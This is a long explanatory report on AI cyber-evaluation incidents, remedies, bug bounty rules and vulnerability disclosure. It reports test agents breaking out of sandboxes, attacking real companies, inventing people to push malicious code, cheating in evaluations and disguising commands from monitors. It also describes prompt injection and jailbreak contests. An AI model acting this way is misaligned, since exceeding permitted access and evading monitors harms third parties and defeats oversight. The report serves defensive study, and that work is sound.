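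OpenAI stopped the test and later shut down the research model. It has since restricted outside connections from its research systems and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. It has also expanded the software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff at any hour to the most serious problems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

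OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The rule about pausing may be the more important change, because in June the alert worked and staff let the test continue.

### Similar failures elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of those runs, across three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three involved an environment provided by Irregular, an outside company that helps test Anthropic's models. Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed its own incident, described in its *Incident Report*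 (2026).

| Date | Tester and model | Fault in the set-up | Harm | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic and Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet open by mistake, and the fictional target shared a real company's name | Theft of login details and access to several hundred rows of company data | Public on 30 July, about three months after the earliest incidents |
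| April 2026 or later | Anthropic and Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 | Internet open by mistake, and the scenario mentioned a software package that did not exist | A malicious package ran on 15 real systems, and the model stole a security company's login details | As above |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic and Irregular, internal research model | Internet open by mistake, and the model could not reach its fictional target | A scan of about 9,000 targets and a break-in at one company | As above |
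| 25–28 July 2026 | AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | Internet open on purpose, with no stated limits on its use and no live monitoring of the test | 19 unauthorised actions, but no known real-world harm | Public on 4 August, a week after detection |

Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's review of September's news. The review does not describe the faults or the harm in either case.

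The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then reasoned again that everything was a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but three uncontrolled incidents are very weak evidence of a trend.

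In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 Mythos 5 runs, a rate of about one in five, and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and Anthropic had not intended to.

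### The same faults and their remedies

Network isolation failed or was missing in every case. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, Anthropic's had an open connection that nobody had checked, and AISI had chosen to allow access. Established practice is to block all outside connections by default and open only those the test needs. The OpenAI case shows that a permitted service needs the same scrutiny as a direct connection, since an attacker can use it as a route out.

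OpenAI's shared login was a second weakness because it let agents with separate tasks write to the same place. The agents later exploited a flaw that gave the login administrator access. Separate logins, each limited to fetching packages for one task, would have made this much harder, but they would not have protected Hugging Face users whose passwords were already public.

None of the three testers had live monitoring that could stop a test when an agent left its permitted area. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts for most tests, after the runs had finished. AISI noticed its incident when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and it ended every run within an hour. This was much faster than OpenAI's response in June, but AISI's agents had already been acting outside the test for up to three days.

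A tester also needs a reliable way to stop a run. Fladgate reports that in another incident, on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company should test its stop mechanism on a harmless agent before relying on that mechanism.

The testers handled notifying the victims better than the other steps. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, but it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before going public. Most of the delay came before the testers knew that anything was wrong. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the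 company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Another fault, which ordinary lists of security controls would probably miss, was that some tasks were impossible or broken. OpenAI's agents faced tasks that no model had solved, two of Anthropic's models had trouble reaching their intended targets, and AISI sometimes misconfigured its prompt so that an agent saw no permitted solution. AISI says this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

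### What testing now requires

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them itself.

- Run the agent in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the tester should check this before every evaluation.
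- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions the test permits, and phrase the limits as instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the agent breaks the limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

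The advice on phrasing comes from the July incidents, in which Anthropic's prompts falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. This gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" remains valid even if someone has left a connection open.

Clear limits may also make a test only slightly less accurate. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the standing instructions and software of its commercial coding product. A tester could perhaps use similar instructions with the classifiers off and still measure how well the model attacks the permitted target.

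AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks have a solution. It also says that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits voluntarily, so prompt wording can only be a second line of defence. On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post on the practices it considers most urgent for developers and plans to develop with industry.

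Monitoring can miss actions that an agent disguises. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. Even so, testers should keep network logs where the agent cannot alter them, so they can detect an outside connection even if the transcript does not show it.

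METR also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deceived or disobeyed their users or escaped from tests.

### Whether the tests worked

AISI describes its incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That description has some merit, because developers learned that their agents would attack third parties to complete a task before such agents were common outside laboratories. The first disclosure also led Anthropic to find incidents that it might otherwise have missed.

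But these tests were meant to measure hacking skill, and they only accidentally revealed the agents' willingness to attack outsiders. The checks meant to reveal such behaviour had missed it. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added a test with a deliberately broken task. AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before its agents began to misbehave, it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

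Testers can also look for this behaviour without involving outsiders. In September AISI reported that, in entirely simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic has run similar tests in which a second model generates the result of every action. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is a reason to make simulations more realistic but does not justify putting at risk a company that never agreed to take part.

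The evidence better supports the opposing view, that security frameworks had left out the test environment. Google's framework, for example, recommends red teaming as a control against every risk, which gives a company little reason to ask what the red team might damage. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

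The frameworks already contained most of the necessary advice. Google recommends least privilege and observable actions for agents in products. These principles would have limited the damage if testers had applied them just as strictly to agents under test. Future rules could explicitly extend them to testing, and Australia's planned law could do so because it also covers development.

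## What reward programmes pay for

Companies also pay outsiders who find weaknesses in their products. Unlike hired red teamers, these researchers work at their own expense and are paid only if a report meets the programme's rules. The rules therefore strongly influence what they look for. A researcher choosing between jailbreaks and prompt injection, for example, has good reason to work on whichever the programme rewards.

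### The rules of a programme

A programme's scope is the set of products and weaknesses the company will pay for. Google opened a separate programme for AI in October 2025. It offers the most for flaws in flagship products such as Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. OpenAI splits its scope between two programmes. A flaw that lets someone reach data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security programme, while a way to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use belongs in the safety programme. Staff from both programmes sort the reports sent to the safety programme and can move a report from one programme to the other.

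The company also sets a standard of proof. OpenAI's safety programme requires researchers to show material harm, reproduce the problem consistently, use their own test accounts and point to a clear fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. To test the email assistant, a researcher would open two accounts, play both the stranger and the user, and fill the user's mailbox with invented files. Using test accounts protects real users but makes some weaknesses hard to demonstrate, such as one that appears only in a mailbox with years of real correspondence. OpenAI also requires anyone who tests MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to follow the terms of the companies that own those tools, so a researcher may be unable to test the assistant's connection to another company's calendar.

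Google bases its rewards on what an attack achieves, while OpenAI's security programme uses four levels of severity, from medium to exceptional. Particle News reports that Google's base rewards are up to $20,000 for rogue actions, $15,000 for theft of sensitive data, and $5,000 each for model theft, help with phishing and manipulation of a model's context. Bypassing access controls or disrupting the service for other users earns less. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000.

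The table compares the main programmes. The entries for Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta describe their rules in 2025.

| Programme | Pays for | Does not pay for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI | Injections that cause an action or leak data, model theft, some other attacks on users | Jailbreaks, false statements by a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other systems | Harmful output | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
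| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, ways to evade a ban | Ordinary jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws, including injections that steal another user's data | Attacks that only influence the model's output | $30,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that work on only a few requests | $25,000 |
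| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in its models, such as extraction of training data | Harmful or false output | Depends on impact |

OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for exceptional flaws of any kind in its products. Google pays up to $20,000 in a programme that covers only AI flaws, and it has other programmes for conventional ones. The highest rewards are therefore a poor guide to which company values AI security most.

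### The email assistant under two sets of rules

Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger's email gets an AI assistant in Gmail to forward private files in six of ten attempts. The report would closely match one of Google's examples, which OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes as an injection that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The researcher could expect up to $15,000 before bonuses.

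If OpenAI had built the assistant, the attack would meet the requirement that a hijack work at least half the time, so it would qualify for the safety programme, which pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. If OpenAI's staff moved the report to the security programme and rated it critical, the base reward could reach $30,000. The researcher has no control over that decision.

Small changes to the finding can change the result completely.

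| Finding | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant forward files, 6 times in 10 | Up to $15,000 | Up to $7,500 |
| The same attack works 1 time in 20 | Possible, if staff can reproduce it | Nothing |
| A stranger's email reliably makes the assistant delete files | Up to $20,000 | Up to $7,500 |
| The assistant forwards files to the wrong person, with no attacker | Nothing | Possible, if the harm is plausible and material |
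| The user coaxes the assistant into writing a fraudulent bank letter | Nothing | Nothing |
| A server error lets anyone open another user's mailbox | A reward from a conventional programme | Up to $100,000, if OpenAI rates it exceptional |

The two companies agree about the stranger's reliable email and the fraudulent letter, but disagree about accidents. Only OpenAI may reward reports of accidents, probably because an agent that harms its user by mistake can do as much damage as one an attacker controls.

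### Why ordinary jailbreaks earn nothing

When OpenAI opened its first programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI now pays for some of these issues but has kept a version of the same test. A report outside the safety programme's listed categories may still earn a reward if it shows a direct path to user harm and a discrete way to fix the problem.

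Google gave three further reasons in 2024, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing all of them may be impossible.

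The problems of duplicates and endless variation also apply to prompt injection. But unlike a jailbreak that produces only text, an injection uses a route that the company can treat as the flaw and close. For example, if two quite different emails both get files out through the same image link, fixing how the application loads images stops both.

The argument about the user's own session is convincing for most jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples of what it will not pay for, rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine, do little harm. The argument is unconvincing for a jailbreak that yields detailed help with a biological weapon, because the people in danger are outside the session. Google accepted that jailbreaks have real negative effects and said that researchers kept asking it to include them. It planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly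 to find ways to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. The AI programme that Google opened a year later still excluded them.

### Failures too rare to qualify

Google's first year of AI rewards shows why companies want attacks they can repeat. The company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in Google's other programmes. But staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and further training can make a fault disappear and later return. When an attempt failed, Google could not tell whether its staff had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the fault appeared only about once in a hundred tries.

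OpenAI's 50% threshold removes most of this uncertainty. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works once in a hundred attempts, they might have to try it 300 times to be about as likely to see it succeed, and a small team that checks reports by hand cannot do that for every claim.

The objection to OpenAI's rule is that a success rate does not measure harm. An attack that works 60% of the time, but only against the few users with an unusual combination of settings, would qualify as a hijack. An email that rarely works would not, even though it is still dangerous if an attacker can send it to every user of the assistant.

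The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks with success rates close to it. OpenAI's announcement does not specify the number of attempts. If staff make ten and require five successes, they will accept an attack with a true success rate of 50% only about 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time. Two researchers with equally good findings could easily get different decisions.

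Companies could relax the rule for reports of the worst outcomes. They already run thousands of automated attacks, so sending one email 300 times to a test mailbox should take little effort, and they could ask the researcher for a script to do it. A lower threshold would bring in more mistaken reports, which take up staff time. The extra work seems justified when the claimed result is the theft of a user's files, but not when it is an odd summary.

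### Prizes for universal jailbreaks

Some companies pay for jailbreaks through separate, limited programmes. They usually ask for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer every question on a list of forbidden ones. The company chooses the list in advance, so nobody has to argue about whether the answers are harmful. Universal jailbreaks are rarer than ordinary ones, which keeps the number of valid reports small. The time people spend without finding one also gives the company a rough measure of how hard its safeguards are to beat.

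Anthropic used two such searches to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first search, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months testing an early version. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

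However, the early version took a lot of computing power. It also refused too many harmless requests, and a filter that blocked everything would have survived too. Anthropic then built a more practical version. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed rose by about 24%.

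Anthropic opened a demonstration of the new version to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with the model over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The two searches tested different versions with different questions, so they do not show that the public was better at the task than the invited researchers. But 3,000 hours without a success in the first search would have been a poor basis for confidence in the second version. The public search was also cheap, as Anthropic paid an average of about $15 per hour of participants' time and most participants earned nothing.

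OpenAI's jailbreak searches focus on biology, and researchers must apply to take part. In 2025 OpenAI ran them for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get through all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. FeedBagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a later round for GPT-5.5, open to people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity.

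A prize for the first success gives researchers who expect to come second little reason to continue, although OpenAI would benefit from learning about a second universal jailbreak that uses a different method. Participants also sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is sensible when a successful answer could help someone make a weapon, but it means outsiders must rely on OpenAI for any account of how well the safeguards worked.

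### How OpenAI's largest reward adds up

OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a main product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000. OpenAI had announced the increase to that maximum, from $20,000, in *Security on the path to AGI* in March 2025.

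The new maximum comes from bonuses that multiply the base. Punto Informatico explains OpenAI's example of an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT. The base of $100,000 is multiplied by 1.30 because the feature is recent and by 1.15 because the report is of high quality. The researcher in the example is also in the top tier of a new loyalty scheme, and the total is $171,925. Division gives the loyalty multiplier:

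100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 = 149,500

171,925 ÷ 149,500 = 1.15

Another of OpenAI's examples supports this figure. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three multipliers to the $30,000 maximum for a critical flaw gives $51,577.50. If OpenAI calculated the reward this way, the roughly eightfold increase comes from a base 4.6 times as high and bonuses that multiply it by a further 1.7.

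Few researchers will receive the full $171,925. Clubic notes that the figure is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone. The loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at the higher of its five tiers, and the extra money for new features comes from short campaigns. A newcomer who submitted an excellent report on an exceptional flaw in an older feature could receive up to about $115,000, plus any bonus for the lowest tier.

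The quality bonus may improve security more than you would expect from its size. To earn it, a researcher has to supply a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers isolate it, see when an attacker could use it and fix it. A 15% bonus on a $30,000 reward is $4,500, probably much less than OpenAI would spend on having its own engineers do the same work.

### Whether higher rewards buy better reports

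Research on Google's programmes gives some support to raising rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of a July 2024 change, when Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the flaws with the greatest impact. Google received more high-value reports afterwards. Experienced researchers turned their attention to these flaws, and the higher rewards attracted skilled newcomers. The study comes from Google Research. It mainly concerns conventional software, so it is weaker evidence about prompt injection, where researchers may be less sure that a report will qualify.

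A reward also has to compensate researchers for the time they spend finding nothing. If a skilled researcher finds a critical flaw in one month out of five, a $6,500 reward averages $1,300 a month, and a $30,000 reward averages $6,000. At the lower rate, people with other well-paid work would search mainly out of curiosity or for publicity.

OpenAI had paid modest amounts for serious findings before the increase. Punto Informatico reports that the security company Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. It also cites access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, with a base reward of up to $100,000. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the lower amount, for instance if the attack required the victim to do something unlikely. Even so, a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on such a flaw could see a twentyfold difference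 between rewards for what sounds like the same result.

### The Hacktron case

In July 2026 the security company Hacktron gained access to an internal repository at OpenAI. OpenAI paid $6,500, and the entry point was outside the programme's scope.

The payment looks low beside OpenAI's own examples. It equals the old reward for taking over one ChatGPT account with a click, although an internal repository could help an attacker reach many more people. In November, OpenAI promised to pay the difference only on rewards from the previous 30 days, so a July award would not qualify.

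On the other hand, a company that applied its scope strictly would have owed nothing. Companies have reasons to leave some entry points out of scope. A supplier may own the system and not have agreed to let strangers attack it, or the company may already know that an old service is weak and plan to shut it down. Paying for every route in would also encourage people to probe systems where a mistake could interrupt a service or expose real data.

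Attackers ignore these limits, however. A researcher who follows them must stop at an excluded entry point, so the company never learns that it leads to an internal repository. Paying the full price for such a finding would encourage more people to test forbidden systems, but researchers who expected nothing would have less reason to report what they find. OpenAI's $6,500 fell between the two, but a discretionary payment gives the next researcher little idea of what to expect.

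One remedy is to base the reward on the system an attack ultimately affects. Microsoft moved in this direction in December 2025, when it began offering rewards for critical flaws that affect its online services even if the faulty code belongs to someone else. Researchers still need permission to test another company's systems, so this approach works best for shared code that anyone can examine on their own machine.

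To test internal systems, a company can instead hire outsiders it has vetted. On the day it raised its rewards, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside its own teams. Hired testers can try entry points that would be too risky to open to everyone, and they get paid even if they find nothing. But OpenAI has to decide in advance whom to hire and where to let them look, and it might not have thought of the route that Hacktron found.

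## What happens to a vulnerability report

When a company receives a vulnerability report, its staff first triage it, which means deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. They then reproduce the problem, fix it, pay the researcher and often publish the details. AI now affects every step, but it has strained triage most, because a person with a language model can write reports much faster than anyone can check them.

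### The surge of reports in 2026

The small team behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, on why it stopped. He said that worthless reports took a serious mental toll and sometimes a long time to disprove, and that many reporters tried to make minor findings sound critical but rarely helped to improve curl. The team once received seven AI-generated reports in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* says the team planned to keep accepting reports on the software platform GitHub but not pay for them.

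Google has far more staff than curl but ran into the same problem. In March it warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports, some about flaws that did not exist and others about flaws that hardly mattered (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme, though it still accepts reports about its software supply chain. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

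Apple limited how many open reports one researcher can have. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that amateurs were using AI to look for flaws and that real reports were getting lost among the false ones.

These three programmes mostly cover ordinary software. Google also directed researchers to its other programmes, so someone who found a flaw in an AI email assistant could still report it. But a similar surge could be even harder to manage in a programme for AI flaws, because staff cannot reject a report after one failed attempt to repeat the attack.

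### What false reports cost

If 15% of the reports a team receives are valid, the team reads an average of about 7 reports (1 ÷ 0.15) for each real flaw. If only 5% are valid, it reads an average of 20.

How much invalid reports affect users depends on how many reports the team can read. If a team receives 100 reports a month and 15% are valid, those reports contain 15 real flaws. If the same 15 flaws arrive among 300 reports, only 5% are valid. A team that can still read only 100 of them, in no particular order, will find about 5 of the flaws that month. An attacker may find the other 10 before the team reads those reports.

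The number of valid reports can rise even as their share of all reports falls. If a programme goes from 100 reports, 15 of them valid, to 600 reports, 30 of them valid, the share drops from 15% to 5% while the number of real flaws reported doubles. The programme is then more useful to its users, but much more unpleasant to run.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post quoting the Swedish trade site etn.se, says that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities and credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with some of them. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed 79 flaws in March and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Microsoft's own use of AI probably accounts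 for much of that increase, so the increase is better evidence that AI can find real flaws than that outsiders' reports have improved.

### Remedies for the surge

The curl team tried several remedies before it ended the rewards. LWN reports that a form asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg blames people more than AI, since reporters kept hoping for a large payment and labelled every report critical.

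Companies that host reward programmes can penalise a user across many programmes at once. Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) reports that HackerOne, one of the largest hosts, lists invented technical details, missing demonstrations and mass submission of poor reports as misuse of AI, and permanently bans users for a third offence. A ban works only if the user can't return under another name. Identity checks would make returning harder, but they would also deter researchers who prefer to stay anonymous, including some who fear legal trouble.

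Automated triage could save the most time. In the earlier example of 300 reports with 15 valid ones, suppose software rejects 90% of the invalid reports and mistakenly rejects 10% of the valid ones. That leaves an average of 13.5 valid and 28.5 invalid reports, so staff read 42 reports instead of 300, or about 3 for each real flaw they find. However, they miss 1.5 real flaws a month, which may include the most original findings because those look least like earlier valid reports.

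A dishonest reporter could also use prompt injection against a language model that reads reports, by hiding an instruction to rate the report as critical. A safer design would run the reporter's demonstration in an isolated test environment and record whether it works, because the result depends less on how persuasive the report is. Apple already uses AI to help sort the reports it receives, although people do most of the checking.

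Quotas limit the work of reviewing reports but can block good researchers. The security start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, MacRumors reports. One of them could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario could not report it, because it had reached Apple's limit after eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026. Apple lets researchers ask for a higher limit and has since been reviewing Bynario's findings. Because the limit applies to open reports, researchers wait longer whenever Apple's staff fall behind. A limit that rises as a researcher submits more valid reports would be fairer, although newcomers would still start with a low one.

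A deposit would discourage people from sending reports that are unlikely to be valid. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and an invalid one forfeits a $50 deposit. Someone who sends machine-written reports with a 1% chance of being right would lose about $40 per report on average (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 50), while a careful researcher who is right 60% of the time would still make an average of $580. But $50 is a large sum in some countries, and the company that keeps the deposit also decides whether the report is valid. Deposits would suit AI flaws particularly badly because some attacks work only some of the time. If an attack that works one time in five failed when staff tried it, an honest researcher could lose the deposit.

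Ending rewards, as curl did, removes the motive for careless reports, but also part of the motive for careful ones. It makes most sense for a volunteer project with little money and many users who would report flaws anyway. For a company such as Google, it seems more promising to require a demonstration that software can check and to limit how many reports each researcher can submit, raising the limit as their record improves. There is little evidence for any of these remedies, because public accounts give hardly any figures from before and after they were introduced.

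Some AI companies are also helping to pay for the work their products have created. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, partly to deal with worthless reports.

### Reproducing and repairing a flaw

To reproduce an ordinary software flaw, staff need the right version of the program and the researcher's instructions. For an AI flaw, they also need the exact model, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the agent could use, the content of the mailbox and the number of attempts. The developer may have replaced the model since the researcher tested it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) identifies five AI vendors that gave lack of reproducibility as a reason to exclude some AI flaws from their programmes.

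Repair is becoming a bottleneck for all software, because AI is better at finding flaws than at fixing them. TechRadar reports that researchers at the password company 1Password tested AI-written patches in August 2026. Of these, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed how the application behaved, and only about 26% were clean. More than a third of these last two groups were fragile and did not fully address the underlying problem. The results improved considerably when the researchers gave the AI more background about the software. Companies can therefore use AI to draft a patch, but someone has to test it against other versions of the attack.

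A flaw in a model is even harder to fix because no single patch will work. Two vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded certain AI issues for this reason. The makers of the email assistant would have to combine several partial defences or restrict its permissions.

Retraining can also bring a flaw back, whereas a corrected line of ordinary software stays corrected until somebody edits it. The same weights in a model contribute to many behaviours, so training that makes the assistant better at following long documents may also make it more likely to follow instructions hidden in them. In a review of its first year of AI rewards, Google said it had seen faults disappear and later return after further training.

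Companies can reduce this danger by saving every successful attack and retrying it many times on each new model, in several wordings. If a repaired assistant resists an attack 30 times in a row, the developer can be 95% confident only that the attack's success rate is below about 10%. If the attack used to work 60% of the time, the repair has made it much less effective, but it may still work occasionally.

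The flaw may also affect several companies' products. Sometimes the companies rent the same model, so the one that receives the report cannot retrain it. Separately trained models can also share a weakness. In Gray Swan's contests, for example, the same messages worked against several developers' agents. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several providers that invisible characters in a text could mislead their language models. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

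### Paying the researcher

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. When many people search the same software with similar AI tools, several may find the same flaw within days. This gives them a reason to report as early as possible, often before they have checked the finding properly.

As flaws become easier to find, programmes may do better to spend more of their money on repairs. When Google paused its open-source programme, it took a small step in this direction by encouraging researchers to try its Patch Rewards Program instead. A reporter who has to supply a working patch does some of the repair work, which is in short supply, but the 1Password results suggest that staff would still have to check machine-written patches carefully.

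Companies disagree on whether finding AI flaws should earn more or less than conventional security research. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### What vendors' disclosure policies say

A researcher can report a flaw privately only if the company has a way to receive the report. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research company Gartner. The vendors ranged from developers of large models to makers of data science software.

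| Way to report a flaw | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Programme with rewards | 40% |
| Policy for reports, without rewards | 16% |
| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| None that the researchers could find | 36% |

Model developers did much better than other vendors. Only 8% of them gave researchers no way to report a flaw. About half mentioned AI in their policies, compared with 18% of all vendors. A researcher who finds a flaw in a small company's email assistant may therefore have more success reporting it to the company that supplies the model, even if the fault lies in the assistant's permissions.

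Of the 14 policies in the study that mention prompt injection, 10 (71%) put it in scope. Only about 4% of all 264 vendors explicitly accept reports of it. Jailbreaks are in scope in 3 of the 11 policies that mention them, and false statements by a model in 1 of 7.

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. The policy of Cursor, an AI coding tool, did not, yet the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues studied what companies wrote rather than what they did, so they could not tell how often companies with such policies reject reports of AI flaws. They also did not see private programmes, and several companies have changed their rules since the study ended in August 2025.

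Vendors' published policies also don't match the harms reported in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of visible failures. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems, but don't argue that vendors should pay for reports of them. That is sensible, since a company can learn from complaints about false answers without treating each one as a security flaw.

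### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks the researcher to keep the details private until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then agrees a publication date. This works well for a flaw with a clear fix. With prompt injection, the company has to judge when a partial defence is good enough, and a researcher who disagrees may have to wait a long time to publish. A fixed deadline, which the two sides could extend by agreement, would protect users better, because users who know about the danger can at least disconnect a risky assistant.

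*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard reports for AI flaws, a safe harbour for the people who look for them, and a way to notify every affected developer.

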